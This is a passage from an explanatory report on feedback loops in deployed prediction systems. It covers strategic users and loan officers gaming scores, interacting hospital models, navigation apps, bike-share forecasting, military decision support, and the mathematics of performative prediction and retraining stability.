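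A language model graded the briefs and agreed only moderately with human graders. The human graders, who read a fifth of the briefs, found a larger advantage, so the model's grading probably did not create the effect. Kewenig and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. They also found that people who had planned were more likely to remember the topic of their first brief three days later (65% compared with 46%), but only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

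In decision support, ratings are therefore least reliable for features that make people think. The alert that a doctor finds most irritating may be the one that prompts her to reconsider, and a developer who trains the system on her ratings will gradually remove it.

### Choices made to teach the model

Users can also change their behaviour because they know a model is learning from it. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals.

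Those participants rejected more unfair offers, which cost them money. They did so even when they would never face the AI themselves, so they were apparently trying to make it fairer to other people. When they played again later, knowing they were no longer training an AI, they still rejected more unfair offers than people who had never trained it.

A developer who treats responses meant to train an AI as ordinary behaviour will misjudge how people normally act. If someone who would normally accept $2 out of $10 rejects it to get the AI to offer more, the AI learns that people don't accept $2. The participant may have wanted this, and the rejection is perhaps a better guide to how the AI should behave than what people accept when nobody is learning from them, but it is a poor prediction of what they would accept in that case. A doctor might similarly dismiss borderline alerts in the hope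 that the next version will send fewer. Her dismissals would then be misleading as labels for each patient, even though they express her sincere opinion about the alert threshold.

### Entering data to get the wanted score

Operators who disagree with a score can sometimes change its inputs instead of overriding it. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied this in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), which covers roughly 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank. The bank calculated each score entirely from facts such as income, and paid its loan officers partly by how much they lent. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers often entered it again with different figures until it passed. Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often than their final scores implied.

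In Colombia, interviewers collected household data for a poverty score that determined access to social programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores began to cluster just below the cut-off of 47 after local officials learned the formula in the late 1990s.

Falsified inputs also harm people who report honestly, once the developer retrains the model on them. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers with a recorded income of $3,000 a month. The figure is true for 80 of them, of whom four default. An officer inflated it for the other 20, of whom four also default. The records show that 8% of people with this income default, although the rate among those who actually earn it is 5%. The new model will therefore overestimate the risk of lending to honest applicants with this income. It may also put more of them below the cut-off,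 which gives officers another reason to inflate the figures.

### Applicants who adapt to a scoring rule

Applicants can respond to a rule as well. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters analysed this as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The decision-maker announces a rule, and each applicant then changes their features if the benefit exceeds the cost.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 60. Applicants can raise their score by moving money between accounts, which costs them $10 a point and doesn't affect whether they repay. If a loan is worth $100 to them, everyone who scores between 50 and 60 will pay to reach 60, and the lender will approve borrowers it didn't want. A lender that expects this can raise the cut-off to 70. Only people with a true score of at least 60 will then find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, so the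 lender will approve the group it originally wanted.

Applicants bear the cost. Someone with a true score of 60 qualified for the loan under the original rule but now has to spend $100 to raise their apparent score to 70. Smitha Milli and colleagues pointed out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that this burden can be heavier for disadvantaged groups. If shuffling money costs poorer applicants $20 a point, they can afford only five points, and those with true scores between 60 and 65 lose loans that richer applicants with the same scores receive.

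The lender's other option is to keep the rule secret so that applicants can't exploit it. The Home Office defended secrecy about the Streaming Tool on these grounds, and the chief inspector accepted that unscrupulous applicants might exploit a detailed explanation. But secrecy also prevents honest applicants from finding errors. A visa applicant who didn't know that nationality could lead to a red rating had no way to contest it, and the tool's feedback loop became public only through litigation.

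### Gaming and correction

A change that improves a score can reflect a correction, a real improvement or gaming, and the software can receive the same number in all three cases. Suppose a nurse enters a breathing rate of 28 and the ward alert goes off. If she realises that she counted just after the patient had walked back from the bathroom, recounts ten minutes later and enters 20, she has corrected the record. If she gives him pain relief and his breathing slows to 20, she has improved his condition. If she enters 20 without counting because she is tired of the alert, she is gaming the system.

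These cases differ in whether the record still matches the patient and whether the patient has changed. The same distinction applies to loan applicants. Paying off a debt raises a score and makes repayment more likely, so a lender should welcome it, while moving money between accounts only raises the score. A rule that relies on causes of repayment encourages people to improve, but one that relies on mere signs of it encourages them to fake those signs.

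Developers seldom know which of these happened, but the direction of the changes can help them tell. Honest mistakes should overstate an applicant's income about as often as they understate it. If nearly all of an officer's changes raise the score, and most are for applicants just below the cut-off, gaming is a likely explanation.

Selective checking is another possible explanation, because people mainly look for mistakes in decisions they don't like. Suppose 500 applicants are just above the cut-off and 500 just below, and honest data errors have put 50 in each group on the wrong side. Officers recheck only the refusals and correctly fix all 50 errors there, which reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 50. But all the remaining errors favour the applicant, so a model trained on these records will slightly overrate applicants near the cut-off. The bank could find out which explanation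 is right by rechecking a random sample from both sides.

A developer who treats all changes in users' behavior as gaming will discard the most useful information users provide. Child-welfare workers, for example, were often right to disregard miscalculated risk scores, although they too were acting against the system.

### Steering a recommender

Users of consumer platforms supply the data for their own recommendations, and many deliberately change their behaviour to influence what they are shown. Sarah Cen and colleagues tested this with a music player they built for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They told some listeners that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. Nearly half of the participants said they adjusted their behaviour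 on real platforms, and some ignored content they enjoyed to avoid getting too much of it.

A platform that takes each click as a sincere opinion of the song will misread these listeners. They are using an indirect method to get what they want because they lack a direct one or don't trust it. This isn't cheating, since the system is meant to give them what they want. Their distrust has some basis. The Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's controls with data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Compared with doing nothing, telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. The "dislike" button prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%.

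Mozilla judged similarity partly with its own model, and volunteers who install such an extension are probably more dissatisfied than most users. Even so, a user who clicks "not interested" and sees similar videos the next day has a reason to try something else, such as skipping videos quickly or opening a second account. The platform then has to infer from this behaviour what the user had already stated directly.

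## Systems with several models and many users

A hospital may use separate models to predict deterioration, sepsis, kidney injury and death from the same patient records. When staff act on one model's alert, they change the data that the other models depend on. A different problem arises when one system advises many people at once. A shortcut that saves one driver ten minutes can become congested if an app recommends it to everyone.

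### Two models in one intensive care unit

Akhil Vaid and colleagues studied the first problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). They simulated the use of prediction models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, varying how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked.

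Two of the three results from Vaid and colleagues are losses of specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. The researchers held sensitivity at 90%, so any loss of accuracy had to appear as extra false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die. A model with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. If its specificity is 80%, it also flags 180 of the 900 who will survive. If its specificity fell to 60%, doctors would get 360 false alarms and the model would still catch 90 of the patients who will die.

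| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model once, after doctors have used it | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Developers build a mortality model after doctors have begun using a kidney-injury model | Specificity falls by 8% to 15% |
| Doctors use both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The retraining result involves only one model. Patients saved by treatment closely resemble those who died, so the retrained model has to flag more survivors to catch 90% of deaths.

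In the second scenario, the mortality model is new and its developers may not know about the kidney model. Suppose 1,000 patients have early signs of kidney trouble. Of those who develop kidney injury, 25% die, compared with 5% of the rest. Acting on the kidney alerts prevents half of the injuries.

| | Without kidney alerts | With kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney injury | 400 | 200 |
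| Deaths among them | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths among the others | 30 | 40 |
| Total deaths | 130 | 90 |

A mortality model trained on the second column learns that these early signs carry a 9% risk of death, which is correct while the kidney alerts are on. If the hospital switches the alerts off, or another hospital adopts the mortality model without them, the risk is 13% and the model underestimates it.

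The same numbers illustrate the third scenario. A mortality model trained before the kidney alerts existed gives a patient a 13% risk at admission. Her doctor then acts on a kidney alert, which lowers her risk to 9%, but the screen still shows 13%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary of the study, points out that a new prediction would need new data, which can be costly or impractical to gather. A score like eCARTv5, which the software recalculates with every observation, should have less of this problem than one calculated once at admission.

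### What assumed adherence can show

The ranges in these results reflect different assumptions about how often doctors act on alerts and how often treatment works, so they are not margins of error. For example, a model might flag 90 patients who would otherwise die. If doctors act on 80% of the alerts and treatment saves half of those patients, 36 survive. If doctors act on 30% and treatment saves a tenth, only about three survive, and the records barely change. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know either rate in advance.

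Other simulations have assumed fairly small effects. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* assumed that seeing a patient prevents 10% of the hospital readmissions that would otherwise happen, and also tried 5% and 20%. It cites a meta-analysis in which prevention programmes reduced readmissions by 18% on average. Deaths in intensive care differ from readmissions, but an effect of that size would change far fewer outcomes than a treatment that prevented half of them.

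The simulation can therefore show that a useful model may damage another and which conditions make the damage worse, but not how much accuracy a particular hospital has lost. It also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data, so Vaid goes further than the evidence in telling Mount Sinai that the findings apply equally outside health care. The findings should carry over where people can change the predicted outcome, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

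Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating models that worked in every setting. They recommend that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. When a hospital uses several models, each model's developers need these records for all the other models too. For example, the developers of a mortality model could not tell from its alerts alone why patients with early kidney trouble were no longer dying.

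### When everyone gets the same directions

A crowd can change an outcome that none of its members could change alone. Balcarcel and colleagues borrow an example from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens*, in which a news report forecasts that oil will rise by $20 within a week. Buyers rush in, and the price may rise even more than forecast. Traffic advice, by contrast, is usually a self-negating prediction, one that people make false by acting on it.

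Suppose 1,000 drivers travel to the same town each morning. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. The back road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 25 cars. Without an app, everyone uses the main road, and the trip takes 30 minutes. An app then detects that the back road is empty and would take 15 minutes, and sends all its users there.

| Drivers who follow the app | Back road | Main road | Average for all drivers |
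|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 10% | 19 min | 28 min | 27.1 min |
| 25% | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 50% | 35 min | 20 min | 27.5 min |
| 75% | 45 min | 15 min | 37.5 min |
| 100% | 55 min | 10 min | 55 min |

When few drivers use the app, it helps everyone, including drivers who don't have it. When more than 25% use it, its users would be better off on the main road, and above about 58% the average journey is longer than it would be without the app. The advice is still sound for any one driver who receives it, because the back road is faster when the app checks.

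The next morning, an app with 50% of drivers finds that the back road took 35 minutes and the main road 20. It sends everyone back to the main road, which takes 30 minutes again, and the following day the back road looks attractive once more. (Whether such a cycle settles down depends on how strongly people respond, which is a question for convergence theory.)

The app could avoid this by giving its users different advice. If it sent 250 of its 500 users down each road, every journey would take 25 minutes. Sending about 290 to the back road would lower the average slightly more, to 24.9 minutes, but those drivers would take about two and a half minutes longer than the others. In this example, almost all of the benefit comes from coordinating drivers rather than from asking some to accept slower journeys for the sake of the rest.

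Competition makes coordination harder. If two apps each have 25% of drivers, either could get the ideal result by sending all its users to the back road, as long as the other did nothing. If both send their users there, the back road takes 35 minutes. Each company's forecast is then wrong because the company did not know what the other was about to recommend.

Cornacchia and colleagues found a similar threshold with a traffic simulator. Pedreschi and colleagues report that navigation services in that study could increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once enough drivers used them. Real apps update their advice during the journey and their users don't all leave home at once, so the cycles should be milder than in the example. Simulation results depend heavily on the assumptions used, and the threshold in one city may be a poor guide to the threshold in another.

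### A better forecast and more outages at Citi Bike

Forecasts, staff decisions and riders' responses all affect the same stock of bikes in a bike-sharing system. Citi Bike in New York is the largest such system in the United States, with over 1,800 stations and 26,000 bikes, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Riding Forward* (2023). Riders can't rent from an empty station or return a bike to a full one. Staff move bikes between stations, and a programme called Bike Angels gives riders points for renting or returning bikes where it would help.

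Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a System Dynamics Framework for Human-ML Decisions*, studied bike sharing with data from August 2023. They began with a feedback loop in the demand records. The records miss people who find a station empty and walk away, so recorded demand is too low. A forecast based on it leads staff to supply too few bikes, and the station runs out again. Airlines have much the same problem with seats. Sankaran and colleagues replaced unusually low and high figures with averages for the same station and time of day, which helps only if the station usually had bikes at that time.

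They then compared a neural network with exponential smoothing, a standard method that averages past demand and gives recent periods more weight. At one station, Broadway and East 21st Street, the network's squared error was 28% lower for rentals and 19% lower for returns. Yet when they simulated four days of restocking based on each forecast, the network's plan led to 72 outages and the simpler method's to 37. (An outage here is a bike or a dock that was missing when someone needed it.)

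The reason is that errors in a station's stock add up:

bikes now = bikes at the start + returns so far − rentals so far

Suppose one forecast of bike returns alternates between three too high and three too low in successive ten-minute periods. Its mean squared error is 9, but the stock estimate based on it is never off by more than three bikes. Another forecast is one bike too low in every period. Its mean squared error is only 1, but after four hours the stock estimate based on it is off by 24 bikes.

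The network had an error of the second kind. Over the test it predicted 59 too few returns and 18 too many rentals, so it underestimated the stock by a total of 77 bikes. Staff following its plan would have delivered bikes to a station that was about to fill up anyway. Exponential smoothing was also biased, predicting 59 too many returns, but its rental errors cancelled out. After Sankaran and colleagues corrected the network's bias, it predicted 29 too many returns and 17 too many rentals, which nearly offset each other. The original network had doubled the outages, but the corrected one led to 22% fewer than smoothing. Its squared error hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have missed the improvement.

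In the last step, Sankaran and colleagues added riders and the people who run the system, simulating two nearby stations with opposite patterns of demand. A rule represented the manager, combining the forecast with the actual stock and offering riders points when the risk of an outage seemed high. They tested 108 combinations of settings on each of four days. Incentives led to fewer outages than no incentives in only 189 of the 432 scenarios.

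The manager's reaction time mattered most. When the perceived risk took 30 minutes to adjust to new information, incentives helped in 89 of 144 scenarios. They helped in 81 with a delay of 60 minutes, and in only 19 with a delay of 120 minutes. A slow manager keeps rewarding riders for bringing bikes to a station that has already recovered, so the other station runs short. The incentives then reverse, sometimes several times a day, much like the app's advice about the two roads.

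A shorter delay did not always give better results, however. With a narrower target range for the stock, the 60-minute delay did slightly better than the 30-minute one, because acting on outdated information about risk happened to shift bikes at a useful time. On the day with poor forecasts, incentives helped in only eight of 108 scenarios, and seven of those used a long planning horizon with quick updates on the actual stock, or something close to that combination. A setting that works well with one forecast may therefore work badly with another, so a company that replaces its forecasting model should also retest the rules its staff use.

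These results come from two stations and one month of data, and no real manager or rider took part in the simulation. Sankaran and colleagues also started both stations empty, because the starting stock their method recommended led to too few outages to compare. On those four days, putting the right number of bikes out overnight would have prevented more outages than any refinement of the incentives.

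### Military decision support as a chain

In a military operation, the person who decides may see only the end product of many other people's work. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes networks of sensors, data and software in which one system's output is another's input. Some systems describe what is there, some predict what an enemy will do, and some recommend an action. The review cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting work, so a commander's options depend heavily on what those staff pass on.

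Project Maven, an American programme that began in 2017, is one of the better-documented examples. It was first meant to find objects in drone video, of which the military had more than four million hours by 2019. Thousands of people labelled and organised the data. The software now combines several kinds of sensor data on a map, where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Moore said people checked the recommendations and made the decisions. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that they could not independently verify official accounts like this one.

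The first military argument for these systems is that there is too much data for people to review, since nobody can watch four million hours of video. Bode (2025) adds in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that some armed forces, including Japan's and Britain's, are short of staff. There is also a humanitarian argument. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the law of war requires commanders to assess information from all available sources and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Software that analyses more information, faster, could help them do both, depending on how people build and use it.

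### From labels to a commander's options

A system recognises missiles by comparing an object with others that people have labelled as missiles, so errors and omissions in those labels affect its later outputs. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that tries to identify threats from the way people walk. If its training data include few disabled people, it may flag a civilian with an unusual gait as a threat.

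Someone also has to choose a threshold. Suppose software scans 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are military.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 99 | 495 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 48% | 16% |

A commander who asks for more targets may get the second list, which has 401 more vehicles, 396 of them civilian. Specificity has fallen only from 99% to 95%, but civilian vehicles are so much more common that they now make up most of the list.

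The list then influences what people consider. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on Daniel Kahneman's finding that people reason mainly from the information in front of them. An officer can see every vehicle on the list, but has to make an effort to think of reasons to reject one, or of a different plan. This can happen without automation bias, since it can occur even when nothing on the screen contradicts the officer's own evidence. Greipl makes a related legal point, that software can affect how a commander classifies people as combatants even if it never formally classifies anyone itself.

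A longer chain of steps is also more likely to contain an error. Suppose a recommendation depends on identifying a vehicle, locating it, estimating who is nearby and choosing a weapon. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all four are right about 81% of the time. In practice one error often causes others. For example, a wrong location also gives a wrong estimate of who is nearby. Separate analysts used to be able to catch mistakes at each step. The ICRC warns that software which merges the steps into one output may leave a person able only to approve or reject a finished plan.

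Military systems have a feedback loop that hospital systems don't, because the enemy tries to mislead the software. Soldiers who learn what it looks for will disguise their vehicles or move differently. The ICRC expects such deception to make training data out of date quickly. If the military also retrains the model on targets that its own analysts approved, the new model could repeat their mistakes. The same problem can arise when doctors label patients after seeing a model's answer.

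### Where the saved time goes

If software finds a target in one minute instead of an hour, a commander can use the other 59 minutes to check that target or to look for more. The humanitarian argument for these systems depends on commanders using the time to check, and much of the criticism concerns their using it to find more targets. The ICRC notes that armed forces have sometimes reduced civilian casualties by deliberately slowing down.

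Checking can also use up all the time that the software saves by detecting an attack sooner. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, so leaders have little time to think. Amoroso and colleagues argue that even a very accurate system can give a false alarm, which leaders would have to rule out before acting. If the software saves five minutes and verification takes an extra seven, leaders have two minutes less. Early-warning software could still be useful, because leaders have to verify alarms from existing systems too, but detection speed alone is the wrong measure of its value.

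In other cases, commanders create the time pressure themselves. Amoroso and colleagues discuss Israel's use of decision support in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The public evidence on this is of very uneven quality. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have acknowledged using AI tools to help identify targets, and according to official figures, 15,000 targets were attacked in the first 35 days. These figures don't show how many of the targets came from software or how carefully anyone checked them.

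The most serious claims come from unnamed sources quoted by +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to these reports, a system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Staff found a sample of its results about 90% accurate and then stopped making full checks. Some reviewers allegedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The IDF disputes this account. In a June 2024 statement, it said the systems only help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence and that human analysts always identify the targets.

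Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violates the duty to take precautions in attack. That conclusion depends on the reports, which Nadibaidze and colleagues could not confirm. But whatever the details of this case, if software produces targets faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less attention unless someone limits how quickly targets are sent for review.

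### Responsibility across the chain

The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack remain legally responsible for it, whatever software they used. Bode says that in practice such decisions result from distributed agency, in which the capacity to decide and act is spread across people and machines, including programmers and data labellers who may have made their choices years earlier.

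When several people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say who was at fault. Suppose an air strike destroys a civilian truck. A labeller had marked similar trucks as military, a manager had chosen a lenient threshold, an analyst had approved the truck after a quick look, and the commander had seen a single recommendation. Each may have done what seemed reasonable given what they knew. The ICRC accepts that the way people interact with these systems may complicate efforts to hold individuals criminally responsible.

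The prospect of blame also affects operators' decisions. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will probably be blamed, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. An operator who has doubts about a target may therefore approve it even without trusting the system.

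## When retraining settles, oscillates or runs away

Suppose a hospital forecasts how many patients will fall on a ward next month. Staff take more precautions when the forecast is high, and each month the developer retrains the model on the latest count. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a formula for the simplest loops of this kind. In plain symbols, it is

next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + d)

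Here, s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, b is how much the outcome changes for each unit of prediction, and d is the penalty the developer sets on large predictions. If d is zero, retraining sets the next prediction equal to the last outcome.

Suppose the ward would have 10 falls a month if the forecast were zero, and staff prevent 0.8 falls for each fall forecast. Then s is 10 and b is −0.8. A forecast of 10 leads to 2 falls, so the next forecast is 2. Staff then prevent fewer falls, and the ward averages 8.4 the month after. The feedback can also be positive. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, so people watch those for longer.

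With s = 10 and a first prediction of zero, the formula gives:

| b | d | Next four predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 10, 2, 8.4, 3.28 | Swings, then settles at about 5.6 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 6.7, 12, 16.3, 19.7 | Settles at about 33.3 |

The value where predictions settle is the one that retraining leaves unchanged:

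s / (1 + d − b)

Each round multiplies the distance from that value by b/(1 + d). With b = 0.5 and no penalty, the distance from 20 halves each time. With b = −0.8, it shrinks by a fifth and changes sign, so the predictions alternate between too high and too low. Retraining settles whenever b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. For b = 1.2 without a penalty, the formula gives −50. A prediction of −50 would come true in the arithmetic, but retraining from any other starting point moves further away from it.

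Real outcomes have limits, so runaway forecasts rarely grow forever. With b = −1.2, the formula gives 10, −2, 12.4 and ever wider swings, but a ward can't have fewer than zero falls, so its forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0.

The same arithmetic shows when drivers stop swinging between two roads. In the earlier example, the roads take the same time when 250 cars use the back road, and each extra car there adds 0.06 minutes to the difference in travel time. If k drivers change roads for each minute of predicted difference, b is −0.06k, and the swings die out if k is below about 17. An app that sends all its users to whichever road looks faster, even by a minute, has a k far above that.

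### What two updates reveal

A developer can work out b from two successive updates. If the predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, the changes are 5 and 2.5. The second change divided by the first is 0.5, which is b when there is no penalty. With a penalty, b is that ratio multiplied by 1 + d. Without one, s is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the settling value is 20. The developer could deploy 20 at once and skip the remaining rounds.

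This works only if nothing else changes. Suppose s rises from 10 to 12 before the second update because people have more free time. The third prediction is then 19.5, the ratio is 0.9, and the developer concludes that b is 0.9, s is 6 and predictions will settle at 60, when they will actually settle at 24. Hardt acknowledges that successive changes no longer isolate b when the environment changes too. Chance can cause similar errors, since a ward that averages 10 falls a month will often have 7 or 13.

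### The penalty as a damper

Statisticians call a penalty like d regularization. Developers usually add it to stop a model from fitting the noise in its data, but Hardt shows that it also controls feedback. The developer chooses the prediction f that minimises

(f − outcome)² + d × f²

and the answer is the outcome divided by 1 + d. With d = 0.5, each new prediction is two-thirds of the last outcome, which reduces a feedback of 1.2 to an effective 0.8.

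The prediction settles at 33.3 minutes, but people actually watch for 50, so the model stays a third too low. Hardt claims that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. A second video with s = 20 and the same feedback would settle at 66.7, twice as high as the first, which is the correct ratio. A correct ranking is enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but not for a doctor who compares a patient's risk with a threshold.

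Even the ranking depends on b being the same for every item. If b is only 0.5 for the second video, that video settles at 20, below the weaker video's 33.3. Hardt's analysis covers feedback that varies between items, where the settled predictions need not be proportional to s.

When feedback is uniform, retraining can recover even a weak signal. Suppose a click depends 90% on a video's predicted appeal and 10% on its quality. Each new prediction is then 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the quality, so the predictions settle exactly at the quality. But the error shrinks by only a tenth per round, so removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly retraining.

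For rankings, Hardt's alternative to the penalty is to rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Suppose two videos have s of 0.8 and 0.6, b is 2, and the first predictions wrongly rate them 0 and 1. Without rescaling, both predictions grow forever and the worse video ends up with twice the prediction of the better one. With rescaling, the better video overtakes it in the fifth round.

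### The general condition

Most models have many inputs, and people's reactions can change the inputs as well as the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a distribution map in place of s and b. The map gives, for each possible model, the data that would result from using it. The developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to them and repeats. If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable.

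The sensitivity of the map, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one data set into the other. On the ward, raising the forecast by one changes the number of falls by 0.8, so ε is 0.8. Retraining is certain to settle on a single stable model if

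ε × g / c < 1

where c is the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that the developer minimises, and g is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. For squared error with the penalty d, g is 2 and c is 2(1 + d). The condition becomes ε < 1 + d, the same as before.

The condition on ε means that similar models must lead to similar data. A limited g means that a small change in the data can't abruptly change the slope of the loss. Curvature ensures that there is one clearly best model, which a slight change in slope can't move far.

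If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to settle even when feedback is weak. Suppose the model is a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is a hundredth of that number, and the loss is the model times the outcome. If the model is 1, the outcome is 0.01, and the model that minimizes the loss on that data is −1. The outcome then becomes −0.01, for which the best model is 1, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

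Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing, but it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with 18,357 real credit records, in which applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change, but not when they were easy to change. They also tested adjusting the model slightly each round instead of refitting it completely. None of their simulations met the theoretical condition for that method, but it still settled in those where features were harder to change.

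The records were real, but a formula determined how applicants reacted. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues say they know of no study that recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Recording one would require deploying many different models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical, and the effects of untried models would still be unknown. The theory therefore explains what can happen, but no measured value of b is available yet for a hospital alert.

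### Stable, most accurate and best for people

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces. Another model would produce different data if it were used instead, and might have a lower error on that data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data it would produce. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a bank.

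Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it charged everyone the same interest rate, 70% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group would pay on time. Instead, it gives lower interest rates to people it predicts are more likely to pay on time. For every 10 percentage points that a group's predicted share of on-time payers is above or below 50%, the actual share rises or falls by 2 points.

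| Model | Predicted (strong, weak) | Actual (strong, weak) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error in use | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions exactly match the rates that result. The last model exaggerates the difference between the groups but still has a lower error, because exaggerating it pushes the groups' outcomes further apart and makes each borrower easier to predict. Retraining would replace this model, since predictions of 77% and 23% would better fit the data it produces.

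Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two ways to reduce error learning and steering. A model learns when it fits people as they are, and steers when it changes them so they are easier to predict. In the example, steering gives the bank its lowest error and the weak group its worst payment record. Denying ECMO to patients with a poor predicted chance of survival, as in the earlier example, is a more extreme case of steering. Error measures leave out the harm an outcome does to the affected person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss work on lending by Lydia Liu and colleagues, who count the harm a default does to the borrower as well as the lender's loss.

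Stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between them, but this limit can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed this with a counterexample in which the only stable model is the worst one possible.

Their counterexample is abstract, but it could describe a bus company whose passengers respond to the service it offers. Suppose demand is 0.8 times the level of service, and

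profit = service × demand − service² / 2

At a service level of 10, demand is 8 and profit is 30. A manager who takes that demand as given will calculate that the best service level is 8. Cutting service to 8 reduces demand to 6.4 and profit to 19.2, and the next cut reduces profit to 12.3. Service, demand and profit keep falling towards zero, although any level of bus service above zero would have made money. The airline that protected fewer and fewer seats made much the same mistake.

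This happens when the response of demand to service is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, every level of service loses money, so closing down is the right decision. Above 1, retraining doesn't settle and the company keeps expanding until it runs out of buses, which in this example is the most profitable outcome. Convergence is therefore a poor guide to whether the result is good.

Miller and colleagues recommend anticipating people's response. The developer first estimates how the data depend on the model, then uses that estimate to choose a model. The bus company would have to vary its service and observe how many passengers it gained or lost. This requires more information than retraining does, and a wrong estimate could also lead the company to a bad choice.

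### Sharp thresholds and mixtures of models

Economists argued about self-consistent predictions long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a public economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast can still come true. On a graph of the outcome against the prediction, both running from 0% to 100%, a curve with no breaks must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, at least once.

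A threshold can break the curve exactly where it would have crossed, which is why the hospital alert described earlier kept switching on and off. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students with a low predicted chance of graduating, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off.

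One proposed solution is to use a mixture of models instead of looking for a single stable one. Suppose a group of students has a graduation rate of 60% without help and 85% with it, and the school helps them when it predicts a rate below 70%. If the developer retrains only on the latest year, the predictions alternate between 60% and 85%. If the developer retrains on all the years so far, the predictions start at 60%, 72.5%, 68.3%, 72.5% and 70%, and over time converge to 70%. The school then helps the group in about two years out of five.

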